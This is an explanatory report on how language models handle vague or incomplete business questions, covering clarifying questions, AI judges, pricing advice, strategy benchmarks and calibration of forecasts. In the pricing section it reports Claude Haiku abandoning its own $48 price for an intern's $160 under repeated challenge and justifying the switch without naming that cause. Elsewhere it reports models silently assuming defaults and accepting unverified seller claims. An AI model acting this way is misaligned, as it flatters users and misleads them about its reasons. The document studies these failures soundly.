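A model may look up a fact and still not use it. In another version of the test, Gemini 3.1 Pro read the investor's status in 15 of 15 runs but then repeated a calculator's figure for residents in 14 of them. GPT-4.1 read the required facts in 10 of 10 runs and got none right. It could state the 30% withholding rate when asked, but applied it only if asked for the amount after tax. For the resident investor, GPT-4.1 gave five correct answers out of five when given the text of the current tax rule, and none out of five without it.

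Requiring a model to fill in a field can lead it to guess. When the profile did not include the investor's residence, Gemini 3.1 Pro entered "resident". A firm that requires the model to enter an expected cancellation rate should therefore let it enter "unknown". Otherwise, the model may enter its default assumption, which would look more official in a required field.

To explain their results, Yadav and colleagues propose that context determines how a model reads a question, and that the model's defaults fill in whatever the context leaves out. They formed this explanation after seeing the data and have not tested it separately. They also did not measure how often real investors leave these facts out, so nobody can use their figures to estimate how common frame collapse is.

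### Why an AI judge passes silent readings

Firms often use a second model to check answers before customers see them. This model usually compares the answer with the underlying data, which will not catch frame collapse. In exploratory runs, 31 of 35 misleading answers passed an automatic check that every percentage they quoted appeared in the data.

Yadav and colleagues had GPT-6.1 Sol judge the 162 answers based on single records. The model was not given each user's intended meaning, which would also be unavailable in real use. Given the question, answer and data, it identified 23 of the 44 mislabels. When the researchers added a *data dictionary*, a plain description of what each field measures, the model identified 40. In the inflow example, the dictionary would define "growth" as a change in assets.

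Even with the dictionary, the judge passed 42 of the 52 answers that chose one interpretation of a vague question without saying so. Its instructions were to check whether each answer addressed the question as asked, and an answer based on any interpretation of a vague question does that. If an investor asks for a fund's return, the return of the wrong plan is still a return of that fund. The only fault is that the answer doesn't state which plan it used, and the judge's instructions didn't cover that.

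The judge passed none of the 96 wrong answers when the researchers gave it the dictionary and told it what the user had meant. Yadav and colleagues suggest that in practice a firm could require every answer to state its interpretation, or compute the correct figure for each reading in advance, but they did not test either method. With the dictionary, the judge also rejected 17 or 23 of the 61 acceptable answers, depending on what it knew about the user's meaning, so a firm that blocked every rejected answer would lose roughly a third of its good ones.

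### Well-cited answers to a different question

Like figures copied from a table, citations can support every sentence of an answer to the wrong question. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* tested this with three research agents: GPT-5.4 with search tools and two smaller specialised agents, DR Tulu and Tongyi-DR. The researchers took detailed questions from three benchmarks and removed the scope, the technical terms, the stated preferences or all three. They scored each answer by how well it met the needs expressed in the original question.

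Removing everything cut GPT-5.4's average score on the ResearchQA benchmark from 0.61 to 0.22 and DR Tulu's from 0.79 to 0.29. But the share of cited documents that supported the claims attached to them barely changed on the two benchmarks that measure it, going from 70.9% to 68.8% for GPT-5.4 and from 50.5% to 50.9% for DR Tulu. Neither change was statistically significant.

One question was about using nebulised tranexamic acid, a drug that helps stop bleeding, after tonsil surgery. When the question didn't mention surgery, DR Tulu wrote mainly about people coughing up blood, and its score fell from 0.83 to 0.42. Checking whether each reference supports its claim would not reveal that change of subject.

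When details were missing, the agents seem to have filled the gaps with new topics drawn from what they had learned in training, much as Gemini 3.1 Pro assumed that an investor was resident. Fewer of the words in their search queries came from the user's question, and more came from neither the question nor anything they had retrieved. The agents also found more new documents but did not use them more in later searches.

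The researchers sorted the responses into three groups. In *Ask*, the agent requests the missing information. In *Assume*, it recognises the gap, states an assumption and answers. In *Unaware*, it answers with no sign that it noticed the gap. The table gives the percentage of responses in each group for questions with all three kinds of detail removed.

| Agent | Benchmark | Ask | Assume | Unaware |
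|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 with tools | ResearchQA | 18.1 | 7.6 | 74.3 |
| GPT-5.4 with tools | ScholarQA-Bench | 12.9 | 13.9 | 73.1 |
| GPT-5.4 with tools | DeepResearch Bench | 12.6 | 32.6 | 54.7 |
| DR Tulu | ResearchQA | 0.2 | 12.6 | 87.2 |
| DR Tulu | ScholarQA-Bench | 1.0 | 12.9 | 86.1 |
| DR Tulu | DeepResearch Bench | 1.0 | 51.0 | 48.0 |
| Tongyi-DR | ResearchQA | 1.2 | 6.0 | 92.8 |
| Tongyi-DR | ScholarQA-Bench | 0.5 | 15.5 | 84.0 |
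| Tongyi-DR | DeepResearch Bench | 2.0 | 18.0 | 80.0 |

*Unaware* was the largest group in every row but one. GPT-5.4 produced clarifying questions far more often than the other two models, but usually only when little of the original question remained. On ResearchQA, it did so in 18.1% of runs with everything removed and in 1.7% with only the scope removed.

Quality fell more when agents stated assumptions in three of the four conditions, but this correlation does not show that stating assumptions lowers quality. The agents chose when to state an assumption, and they probably did so more often when the gap in the information was large.

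A hypothetical example shows how that could produce the result. Suppose an answer always loses 10 points for a small gap and 40 for a large one, whether or not the agent states an assumption. There are 100 questions of each kind, and the agent states an assumption for 10 of the small gaps and 50 of the large ones. The average loss is then 35 points with a stated assumption (2,100/60) and about 21 without one (2,900/140). Disclosure appears to lower scores by about 14 points, even though it has no effect in this example.

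The researchers offer a similar explanation. Their comparison also pools agents and benchmarks that differ widely in how often answers state their assumptions. Measuring the effect of stating assumptions would require choosing at random which answers do so. The score also leaves out the main benefit, which is that readers can spot and correct a wrong assumption.

### How often models ask

Models ask for missing information at rates from almost zero to almost 100%, depending on how researchers set up the test. The five open models that Sadi and colleagues tested asked for clarification or declined to answer about a third of the time (31.7% to 35.9%), but the incomplete questions had obvious gaps, such as "this chief" with no chief named. When the models answered anyway, their error rate was 52.0%, compared with 39.1% on the complete questions. Only 27.3% of their wrong answers to incomplete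 questions contained a hedge, compared with 22.3% of wrong answers to complete ones. The researchers instructed the models to answer "accurately and concisely", which may have discouraged them from asking questions or stating assumptions.

Models ask for clarification much less often when a question looks complete. Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, tested ten older models on 1,000 questions, of which 575 had more than one valid interpretation. When asked to classify the questions, GPT-4.1 labelled 75.5% of the ambiguous ones as ambiguous, but when given the same questions to answer, it asked for clarification on 0.3% of them. Claude 3.5 Haiku asked most often, at 4.9%. Su and Cardie conclude that models often recognise ambiguity without acting on it.

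The 75.5% figure overstates how well GPT-4.1 recognised ambiguity, because it also labelled about half of the clear questions as ambiguous. But even an unreliable sign of ambiguity would justify asking for clarification more than 3 times in 1,000. The models generally asked even less when given relevant Wikipedia passages, and Claude 3.5 Haiku's rate on ambiguous questions halved to 2.4%. As with the fund records, models seem to treat a question as answerable when they have material that looks like an answer. "Should we charge $55?" also reads as complete, so a model without special instructions will probably answer it.

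Dai, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *RealFin*, removed essential premises from exam-style finance questions while keeping the questions plausible. Here too, general-purpose models tended to guess, and most models specialised in finance did not clearly identify what was missing. *AgentAbstain* (2026) describes similar results from earlier benchmarks. In one, ten models asked too few questions, especially later in a conversation. In another, agents invented missing inputs for their tools.

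Asking also doesn't help if the model can't use the reply. *FinInteract* (Wang, Kwok and colleagues, 2026) contains 173 questions about company accounts, each with at least two defensible answers. For example, Meta's operating income in 2023 was $46.75 billion for the whole company and $62.87 billion for its apps division alone. A model could ask yes-or-no questions of a simulated user who had one interpretation of the question in mind.

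GPT-5 asked a question in 98.8% of cases but gave the intended figure in only 20.2%. When the researchers told it which reading the user meant and supplied a passage with both figures, it was right 95.4% of the time. Qwen3.5-35B had the best result on the full set, 28.9%, and Claude Sonnet 5 reached 44% on a subset of 50. GPT-4o asked almost every time, but 87% of its errors were refusals to commit to a figure after the user had replied. Forcing GPT-5 to ask four questions cut its score to 1.5%, because it used up its turns on unhelpful questions.

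These scores probably understate how well models do in ordinary use. Wang and colleagues discarded any question for which a model found the intended reading without help in at least two of ten attempts, so a model that guessed was bound to do badly. Yes-or-no questions are also a slow way to choose between several figures, whereas a colleague would ask which figure was meant.

People also struggled. Two finance-literate annotators, allowed one yes-or-no question per case, gave the intended figure 30% of the time. Five others, who chose an answer from the question and passage alone, reported noticing a second defensible answer less than 8% of the time. In *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests* (2025), people working together on a task rarely asked about ambiguous references and mostly acted on an assumption, while models sometimes asked.

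### When a question is worth its cost

A question delays the answer and takes up the user's time, so a model should ask only if the reply could improve the advice enough to justify both. To work this out in the subscription case, suppose the model estimates a 60% chance of losing 8% of subscribers, which would raise profit by $2,200, and a 40% chance of losing 20%, which would lower profit by $2,000.

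average gain from raising the price without asking = 0.6 × $2,200 − 0.4 × $2,000 = $520

If the firm has records that settle the matter, it can raise the price only when that pays:

average gain after asking = 0.6 × $2,200 = $1,320

The question is therefore worth up to $800, far more than a minute of a manager's time costs. If the firm has no such records, the question is worth nothing. Asking about the payment processor's fee is also worth nothing, because no plausible answer would change the advice.

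*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) applies the same logic to an AI assistant, which weighs the expected benefit of each question against the burden of asking it. On a test of how well assistants satisfy people's preferences, the assistant scored 56–59%, compared with 44% for a model trained specifically to ask questions, and it asked about a fifth as many. It also did about 6% better than a version that always asked.

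Simpler instructions tend to push models too far in one direction. In *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, Li, Wu and Meng (2026) found that prompting alone made models either ask about every query or ask questions too vague to help. The researchers therefore turned to training, which is covered later. In *LHAW* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed 64.9% of checkpoints in long tasks when it could consult a supervisor, and 56% when it could instead consult an executive whose time was costly, though it gained more from each question it asked the executive.

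Yadav and colleagues measured the price of caution most directly. They instructed gpt-oss-20b, a small open model, to write down what the question asked for and what each data field measured before answering. On 53 questions with a single ambiguous record, the results were:

| Outcome | Without the check | With the check |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 38 | 9 |
| Questions back to the user | 1 | 33 |
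| Plainly correct answers | 11 | 0 |

The check removed most of the errors, but the model also stopped giving plainly correct answers in cases where it had given them before. When the researchers supplied labelled data that made questions unnecessary, the model still asked a question in 21 of 53 cases and made about as many errors as it did without the check.

The researchers calculated that the check is the best policy only if an unnecessary question does at least half as much harm as a wrong answer, and at most about as much. If it does less harm than that, the model might as well always ask, and if it does more, the firm should leave the model as it was. A rule that lets the model answer whenever the data match the question might improve the trade-off between wrong answers and unnecessary questions, but the researchers did not test one.

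For a single recommendation, stating the assumption often avoids the dilemma. The firm can check "if you expect to lose fewer than about 14% of subscribers" against its own records without waiting for another reply. This works less well when the model's next step takes a lot of work or is hard to reverse. A wrong assumption at the start of a long research report wastes the whole report, and an agent that changes prices in a billing system may lose subscribers before anyone reads its notes. In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, which predates the October 2026 revision, OpenAI expects models working as agents to fill in missing details while carefully controlling their effects on the outside world. The subscription firm's agent could draft the new price list using its assumed 8%, but it should get the firm's own estimate before sending the list to customers.

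## What models' business advice depends on, and how good it is

A model can state the 8% it assumed and still recommend the price rise for another reason, such as a general bias towards growth. The reply alone can't show whether this happened, because the model may be justifying advice it would have given anyway. A better check is to change a detail in the question and ask again. The advice should change if the detail matters to the decision and stay the same if it doesn't.

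### Changing one fact at a time

Suppose the subscription firm tells the model how many subscribers it expects to lose at $55, so that nothing important is missing. The right answer then follows from arithmetic:

| What the firm tells the model | Profit at $55 | Right advice |
|---|---|---|
| It expects to lose 6% | $32,900 | Raise |
| It expects to lose 12% | $30,800 | Raise |
| It expects to lose 16% | $29,400 | Hold |
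| It expects to lose 12% and would still pay the $20 for each one who leaves | $28,400 | Hold |
| It expects to lose 12%, and an intern proposed the rise | $30,800 | Raise |
| It expects to lose 12%, and the question lists "hold" before "raise" | $30,800 | Raise |

Going from 6% to 12% should change the profit figure but not the advice. Going from 12% to 16% should change both, because the advice reverses at 14.3%. The intern and the order of the options shouldn't matter.

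A model that always recommended the rise would be right in four of these six versions, so a good test needs cases where the advice should change. It also needs edits that should not affect the advice, because a model that reacts to every edit will react to the important ones too. Answers vary from run to run, so testers have to ask each version many times. If a model recommends the rise in 85 of 100 runs when the cancellation figure is 12% and in 80 of 100 when it is 16%, that figure hardly affects its advice, even if its replies often mention it.

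The test is also useful where nobody knows the right answer. It may be impossible to prove that a firm should put growth ahead of profit, but running out of cash in three months is a strong reason to put profit first. A model's advice should shift toward profit when someone adds that fact.

### The same strategy for different companies

Models' advice on broad strategic questions seems to vary too little with the situation. Levina (2026), in *Researchers Asked LLMs for Strategic Advice. They Got “Trendslop” in Return*, describes research with Romasanta and Thomas in which leading models almost always chose the same fashionable strategies, whatever the context. The researchers call this "trendslop".

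Researchers gave seven models, including GPT-5 and versions of Claude, Gemini and Grok, workplace dilemmas with two possible answers, such as whether a company should choose long-term or short-term growth, or technology that automates jobs or technology that augments workers. Rogelberg (2026) reports 15,000 simulations in *Meet ‘trendslop,’ the new, AI-fueled scourge of workplace consultants everywhere*, while IBTimes UK's *CEOs Around the World Are Getting the Same Generic Advice From AI* mentions tens of thousands of queries. The models' choices clustered, leaning towards augmentation and the long term, though they should have varied if the details of each case had decided the answers.

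Rewording the question or asking for pros and cons often left the preference in place. Detailed company descriptions reduced it only modestly, according to University of Duisburg-Essen's *AI Strategy Consulting*, a summary of the study. How serious a flaw this is depends on what the descriptions contained. A description of a company's history and products gives no reason to switch from augmentation to automation, but one that mentions a labour shortage threatening to close its factory might.

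Making the model choose between two options probably makes its preference look stronger than it is, because a model that slightly favours augmentation may pick it as consistently as one that strongly favours it. Most firms can also automate some jobs and augment others. Asking the model how it would divide a budget between the two would show how strong the preference is. A two-way choice suits the subscription firm better, because the firm must either raise its price or hold it.

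Sometimes ChatGPT recommended both options instead of one. That can be good advice, but it can also avoid the trade-off the manager asked about. The University of Duisburg-Essen summary suggests treating a mixed recommendation as a warning sign and working out the risks and benefits of each option separately.

The researchers trace the preferences to training text, in which words like "augmentation" have good associations and "commoditization" has bad ones. That is plausible, but the clustering doesn't prove it. The clustering also doesn't show that the advice was wrong, and no one followed the advice to see how it turned out. If long-term investment were the better choice for most companies, an adviser with little information would be right to recommend it to nearly all of them.

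### Who suggested the price, and when

Models can also change their advice too readily. Cohen and Hage-Youssef (2026), in *Confirmation Bias in LLM Pricing Recommendations*, collected more than 350,000 price recommendations for a premium cotton T-shirt from two small models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini. The brief listed the shirt's cost ($12), the target margin and competing brands' prices, including a range of $40 to $95 for premium basics. With no suggestion from the user, Haiku recommended $63.71 on average and GPT-5.4 Mini $56.97.

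The researchers then varied four things:

- the price the user suggested, from $10 to $1,000
- the source of the suggestion, such as an intern, a manager or the consulting firm McKinsey
- whether the suggestion came before the model's first answer or after it
- how complete the brief was

When the suggestion came first, it moved the average recommendation by these amounts:

| Suggested price | Haiku 4.5 | GPT-5.4 Mini |
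|---|---|---|
| $10, below cost | −$0.91 | −$5.26 |
| About 20% below the model's usual price | −$5.38 | −$4.51 |
| About 20% above it | +$6.41 | +$11.42 |
| About 55% above it | +$5.40 | +$17.76 |
| $160 | +$5.20 | +$12.74 |
| $1,000 | +$0.48 | +$5.55 |

When the suggested price was about 20% above a model's usual price, Haiku moved about 45% of the way from its average to the suggestion and GPT-5.4 Mini moved almost 90%. Both models gave much less weight to absurd prices, so the economics in the brief did constrain them. But GPT-5.4 Mini still raised its price by more than $5 when someone suggested charging $1,000 for a T-shirt.

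Some movement toward a suggested price is reasonable because the shirt had no sales history, and a consultant's figure might reflect knowledge that the brief lacked. Haiku gave sources different weight, raising its price by $8.46 when McKinsey suggested $78 and by $5.17 when an intern did. However, it raised its price by $8.53 when the same figure came from an anonymous "previous analysis", slightly more than for McKinsey. GPT-5.4 Mini moved its price by about $11 to $12 in response to the equivalent suggestion, whoever made it. Strangely, when an intern proposed $58, almost exactly the model's usual price, its average rose to $63.04.

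The timing of the suggestion mattered most. In another set of conversations, the user waited for the model to give its own price, then asked, "Are you sure that this is the right selling price?" and said that someone had suggested a different one. When that price was $78, Haiku switched to exactly $78 in 97.5% of conversations, compared with 14.8% when the suggestion came at the start. It switched to $160 in 12.6% of conversations after one challenge and in 83.4% after up to five. GPT-5.4 Mini switched less often. It adopted a price about 20% above its usual one in 32.1% of conversations after one challenge and 68.1% after five, and it never adopted $160.

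In one conversation, Haiku recommended pricing a shirt at $48. When told that an intern preferred $160, it switched to $160 and argued that the fabric, certification and guarantee made the shirt a luxury product with a 92.5% gross margin. The margin is correct, and Haiku acknowledged that the higher price is riskier for a new brand. But the brief already included those product details when Haiku recommended $48. The only new information was the intern's opinion, which Haiku didn't mention in its new justification.

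Every challenge included a price, so the experiment doesn't show what asking only "Are you sure?" would do. Cohen and Hage-Youssef also warn that a model may be equally confident in its revised answer. They collected a confidence score with each price but don't report those scores in their main results.

Giving the models more information did little to reduce the shifts. When the researchers replaced exact costs with ranges, or removed the target margin and the cost of acquiring customers, the average shifts stayed about the same size. Haiku did match the suggested price more often with less information. Its match rate for $78 rose from 14.8% to 27.2% when the margin and acquisition cost were missing. The shifts were smaller when the suggestion was implausible, and Haiku adopted suggestions far less often when they came before its first answer. The obvious precaution for a user who wants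 an independent view is to leave the preferred price out of the question. If the subscription firm writes "My manager thinks $55 is right. Do you agree?", a yes adds less support for the manager's opinion than it seems to.

Marketing copy can have a similar effect on product recommendations. *Incumbent Advantage* (2026) gave three models a choice between a real brand and a fictional one with identical specifications. Adding customer testimonials or claims of authority, such as clinical trials, to the fictional brand's description ended the real brand's dominance 50–73% of the time. Obvious sales pressure, such as warnings of scarcity, did so only about 10–13% of the time. A clinical trial would be a good reason to prefer a product if it had taken place, but the models gave weight to evidence that they had only the seller's word for.

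### Order, and what averaging can fix

Changing the order of two options adds no information, so it is a clean test of whether irrelevant details affect a model's choice. Doshi, Bell and colleagues (2025) used this test in *Generative artificial intelligence and evaluating strategic decisions*, where they had older models compare pairs of business plans and choose the one more likely to succeed. One set of 60 plans came from AI and another 60 from a competition. The researchers also varied the prompt and the role the model played, such as founder or investor.

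Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Promise and Pitfalls of AI in Strategic Decision-Making* reports how often models chose the same plan when the order of two plans was switched. The highest rate was 80.9%, for GPT-4 Turbo, and the lowest was 29.9%, for GPT-3.5. Choosing at random would give 50%, so GPT-3.5 was mostly choosing based on the order of the plans.

Combining many evaluations from different models, roles and prompts gave much better results. The combined scores correlated with human experts' scores at about 0.67 in both sets, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. The plan with the highest combined score was also the experts' favourite in five of ten industries in one set and four of ten in the other. Choosing at random would match the experts in one or two industries, since each had about six plans.

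Averaging works when errors point in different directions. If a model favours whichever plan comes first, asking in both orders gives each plan the advantage once. Repeating a question helps less if the answers share the same errors. A standard formula gives the number of independent answers that *n* related ones are worth, where *r* is the correlation between them:

effective number = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)

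Ten answers with a correlation of 0.9 are worth about 1.1 independent ones. At 0.2 they are worth about 3.6.

A model can agree with experts and still be wrong, because the experts may be wrong and a model trained on the same business literature may be wrong in the same way. To measure accuracy, researchers need to compare the advice with actual business outcomes.

### Predictions that came true

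Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026), in *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, tested models on 30 American technology projects raising money on Kickstarter. They collected and registered all predictions before the campaigns closed, so no model could have learned the results in training. Models and people read the same summaries of about 500 words, without names or any sign of how much a project had raised.

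Each model compared every pair of projects in both orders, for a total of 870 comparisons, and the projects were ranked by number of wins. Gemini 2.5 Pro's ranking had a correlation of 0.74 with the ranking by money raised, and most GPT-5 versions scored between 0.67 and 0.71. Three investors with MBA training scored between 0.04 and 0.45, and a ranking built from the choices of 346 managers scored 0.19. Given two projects, Gemini 2.5 Pro picked the one that raised more about 79% of the time. The best investor did so 67% of the time according to the paper's detailed results, but about 60% according to its discussion.

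This is good evidence that a model's business judgement can deserve some confidence. The margin over people is less certain. With only 30 projects, the gap between Gemini 2.5 Pro and the best investor could be partly luck (*p* = 0.063), and picking the top scorer among 19 models tends to overstate that model's ability. In a second sample of 26 projects, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored about 0.63 and GPT-5, set to think for longer, scored about 0.69, but the researchers recruited no people for comparison.

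The people also did different tasks from the models. Each manager made only three comparisons, so the managers' ranking combines quick choices by hundreds of people, while each investor sorted all 30 projects in one sitting. None of them worked the way an analyst would with a week to research each project.

How the managers compare with the models also depends on the measure. The projects raised between $10 and $481,926, so an investor mainly needs to find the few large winners. The managers' top five raised 85% as much as the five most successful projects, while the best investor's picks raised 50% as much. On this measure, the managers did about as well as the leading models, although they were poor at ranking the whole list.

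Averaging did little to raise scores here. Combining Gemini 2.5 Pro with the best investor lowered the model's score to 0.67. When the researchers ran four cheaper models ten times each, the average score hardly changed. This is consistent with Doshi and colleagues' findings, because a single run already combined 870 comparisons in both orders. That had probably removed most of the random error, leaving the errors that each model repeats.

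The task leaves out much of what makes business advice hard. Everyone received a tidy summary, but a manager's question may omit facts. Competitors didn't respond to the predictions, and the forecasters didn't have to run the projects. Ranking projects is also easier than deciding how much money to put into one.

### Running a company for eight years

Unlike the Kickstarter task, a simulation can test decisions that affect later ones. Allen and McDonald (2026), in *How Well Can AI Do Strategy?*, had 34 models run an imaginary battery company for up to eight simulated years. Each year, the model set prices, forecast sales and divided a research budget between an established battery, which brought in about 80% of revenue, and a new technology. The market for the established battery declines midway through, and the new technology pays off only after years of investment.

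The simulation is a common business school exercise, so the researchers changed the names to stop models from recalling published advice. They scored each run on total profit, total revenue and final-year revenue from the new technology, all weighted equally. They compared the results with the first attempts of 249 MBA students.

OpenAI's o3-mini scored highest, and o4-mini, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash also beat the students' average. More advanced models from later in 2025, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3, scored below that average. GPT-5, for example, made high profits but neglected the new technology. In one explanation, it cited "long lead times and poor fit with current market requirements" as reasons for pausing the research.

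This may not have been bad judgement, because the instructions asked for strategic decisions without specifying a goal. An owner who wanted profit over eight years might have been happy with GPT-5, which lost points partly because the researchers gave growth two-thirds of the weight. To test this explanation, Allen and McDonald added instructions that emphasised the new technology. GPT-5, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro improved only slightly and still did worse than the best smaller models had with the original instructions. A misread goal therefore seems to explain only part of the result.

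The same change of emphasis hurt o3-mini's results badly. Without the change, the model balanced two aims well, but with it, the model spent so much on the new technology that the core business lost money, and the simulation "fired" it early. A manager who adds "we're excited about the new product" to a question might likewise get a different strategy without giving any new facts about the market.

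The comparison with students is inexact because they had studied this kind of dilemma in their course and played in their own time, and some may have used AI despite instructions not to. The simulation also leaves out rivals who make their own decisions, colleagues who resist a plan, and the chance to gather more information before deciding.

GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were among the best at ranking Kickstarter projects but did worse than the average student at running the battery company. Success at one business task is therefore weak evidence of success at another. General test scores may not predict success well either. Csaszar and colleagues found that models with higher scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, tended to rank projects better. In the battery simulation, scores rose along with results on a test of graduate-level science, then fell among the most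 advanced models. The simulation's public page, *BBB Benchmark*, describes this fall as a recent regression, but the models involved date from 2025, and the newer ones firms now use may behave differently.

### Which recommendation is the weak one

A model that is right in 79% of comparisons is wrong in about one in five. A manager who acts on a single recommendation needs to know whether that recommendation is likely to be wrong.

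Suppose two models each make 100 comparisons and get 79 right. The first presents all its choices in the same way. The second marks 60 as safe, of which 55 are right, and 40 as doubtful, of which 24 are right. A manager using the second model can accept the safe choices, which are right 92% of the time, and spend the research budget on the doubtful ones.

The Kickstarter experiment didn't test for this. The prompt required every comparison to end with the same sentence naming the expected winner, so a choice between a popular gadget and a hopeless app ended the same way as a choice between two near-equals. Models might have been able to tell the two situations apart, but nobody asked them for a probability.

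A manager can easily check a model's recommendation by asking again with the projects in a different order. If the model's choice changes, the manager should treat the comparison as undecided, though a consistent choice can still be wrong.

Agreement among repeated answers can also be a misleading measure of confidence. Haiku recommended exactly $65 for the T-shirt in 33% of runs without a suggestion, and in 68.3% when the user said McKinsey had suggested $65. By this measure, Haiku's confidence rose, although the user had added no information about costs, customers or competitors. When challenged, Haiku changed its recommendation for almost any plausible price, so such a change isn't very informative either.

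A more useful check for the subscription firm is to ask again in a new conversation, changing the expected loss from 12% to 16%. If the model still recommends $55, the recommendation is weak, even if the first answer happened to be right.

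## How accurate models' probabilities and ranges are

A manager can also ask a model how likely the price rise is to be profitable, or what range of cancellations to expect. Researchers test how reliable such numbers are by collecting hundreds of them and scoring them against what happened.

### Scoring a probability

*Calibration error* measures how far stated confidence is from accuracy. The scorer groups answers by confidence, finds the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps:

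calibration error = sum over groups of (share of answers × |accuracy − average confidence|)

Suppose a model gives ten pieces of advice at 90% confidence and ten at 60%, and seven in each group turn out to be right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 20 and 10 points, so the calibration error, which is their average, is 15 points. This measure doesn't distinguish the model's overconfidence at 90% from its underconfidence at 60%. Net overconfidence is average confidence (75%) minus overall accuracy (70%), or 5 points.

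Calibration alone, as noted earlier, can't expose a forecaster who always says 60% and is right 60% of the time. The *Brier score* can. It is the average squared gap between the stated probability, *p*, and the outcome, *y*, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't:

Brier score = average of (*p* − *y*)²

Lower Brier scores are better, and saying 50% every time scores 0.25. A forecaster who always says 60%, for events that happen 60% of the time, is well calibrated and scores 0.24. Another who says 90% in half the cases and 30% in the rest, and is right about both rates, is equally well calibrated but scores 0.15.

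The Brier score, where lower is better, also rewards forecasters for reporting the probability they believe. A consultant who thinks a price rise has a 75% chance of paying off expects to score 0.1875 by reporting 75% and 0.25 by claiming certainty. Statisticians call a score with this property *proper*, and developers can build training rewards from such scores.

### Scoring a range

Advisers judged only on coverage can score well with useless ranges. For example, a range of 0% to 100% always contains the share of subscribers who will leave. An adviser who needed exactly 90% coverage could give that range nine times out of ten and an impossible range the tenth time.

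The *Winkler interval score* penalises width as well as misses:

Winkler score = width + (2/*α*) × distance from the range to the outcome, if the outcome falls outside

Here *α* is the stated chance that the outcome falls outside the range. For an 80% range it is 0.2, so each unit outside the range adds 10 to the score. Lower scores are better. If the range is 90 to 110 and the outcome is 118, the score is 20 + 10 × 8 = 100. A range of 80 to 125 contains the outcome, so its score is just its width, 45. With a 99% range, each unit outside adds 200, because the forecaster claimed that a miss was very unlikely.

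Suppose an adviser gives the subscription firm an 80% range of 4% to 20% for cancellations, and 23% of customers leave. The score is the range's width plus 10 times the miss, or 16 + 10 × 3 = 46, and lower is better. A range from 0% to 100% always scores 100, so the narrower range does better unless it misses by more than 8.4 points.

### Ranges that are too narrow

*LLMs are Overconfident* (Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues, 2025) tested models on FermiEval, a set of estimation questions from the Science Olympiad, such as how many pennies would cover Pennsylvania (about 10 trillion). The models gave a low and a high power of ten for each answer. Ranges meant to contain the true answer 99% of the time did so only about 65% of the time.

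The commercial models in the test were small and are now old: GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and a Grok model that the paper calls Grok-3-mini in one place and Grok 4 Fast in another. Asking for more certainty made little difference. GPT-4o-mini's ranges contained the answer 63% of the time when the researchers asked for 90%, 59% when they asked for 95% and 64% when they asked for 99%.

Epstein and colleagues suggest that this plateau occurs because a model's replies leave out the tails of its own distribution. The model has a spread of plausible answers, but each reply draws on only a slice of it. If that slice holds 65% of the probability, a "90%" range covers 90% of 65%, or 58.5%, a "99%" range covers 64.4%, and coverage cannot exceed 65% at any requested confidence level.

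The researchers present this as an assumption, and other explanations are possible. For example, a model's whole distribution might be centred on the wrong answer. But one result suggests that the written ranges do leave out some of the model's uncertainty. When the researchers built GPT-4o-mini's 99% ranges from its token probabilities instead, coverage rose from 64% to 90%.

Newer models' 90% ranges also contain the right answer less than 90% of the time. *QuantSightBench* (Qin and Andriushchenko, 2026) asked 11 models for 90% ranges on 1,000 questions drawn from the news, such as the size of the 2025 silver shortage. About a quarter of the questions concerned business, finance or technology. The models could search older articles, but the answers came out after their training data ended. Gemini 3.1 Pro's ranges contained the right answer most often, at 79.1%, followed by Grok 4's at 76.4%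 and GPT-5.4's at 75.3%. DeepSeek v3.2's did so least often, at 61.5%.

The models widened their ranges when their estimates were less accurate, but not by enough. They also did worse on large quantities. Most had coverage above 80% when the answer was between 1 and 10, but below 65% when it was over 100,000.

Coverage fell further when the question didn't name a confidence level, from 75.3% to 68.2% for GPT-5.4 and from 73.6% to 67.0% for Claude Opus 4.6. So a manager who asks for "a likely range" will probably get one that is too narrow. Asking for a 90% range is better, but on this evidence the manager should treat the result as a 75% range at most.

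### Widening ranges with past errors

*Conformal prediction* corrects a model's ranges using its record of past errors. Imagine that a model gave 80% ranges for cancellations after nine earlier price rises, and the firm knows how many subscribers left each time. The steps are:

1. Measure how far each outcome fell outside its range. If the range was 4% to 10% and 12% left, the number is 2. If the outcome was inside, use minus its distance from the nearer end.
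2. Sort the numbers. Suppose they are −3, −2, −1, −1, 0, 1, 2, 4 and 7, which means that only five of the nine ranges contained the outcome.
3. Add one to the number of cases, multiply by the coverage wanted and round up. This gives 0.8 × 10 = 8, so take the eighth number, which is 4.
4. Extend each new range by that amount at both ends. A range of 4% to 20% becomes 0% to 24%.

Epstein and colleagues worked out the correction on 500 FermiEval questions and applied it to another 500. Coverage came close to the target for all three commercial models. The ranges were wider, but GPT-4o-mini's Winkler score at the 99% level still improved from 238 to 109 because it had far fewer heavily penalized misses.

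The method guarantees at least the requested coverage on average, however poor the original ranges were. The guarantee holds only if the cases are *exchangeable*, meaning that the new case could just as well have appeared anywhere among the old ones. This assumption is reasonable for questions from one collection, but it fails if the firm had no competitor during its nine earlier price rises and a rival has since launched at $45. Many more subscribers might then leave than the old errors suggest, and an extra 4 points would not be enough. Switching to a different model also breaks the guarantee, because the recorded errors came from the old one.

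Even when the guarantee holds, it holds only on average across all cases, so the ranges could nearly always contain the outcome for small price rises and usually miss it for large ones. High confidence also requires many past cases. By the rule in step 3, a 99% range needs at least 99, and few firms have raised their prices that many times.

### GPT-4o and the stock market

In *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?*, Chen, Green and colleagues (2025) compared a model's ranges with a very simple alternative. They gave GPT-4o ten years of monthly returns for an unnamed stock and asked for next month's expected return. As in the finance chiefs' survey, they also asked for the low and high ends of an 80% range.

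In 485 usable cases, the model's 80% ranges contained 69.3% of the returns. Ranges taken directly from the 10th and 90th percentiles of the same data, which an investor could calculate in a spreadsheet, contained 78.0%.

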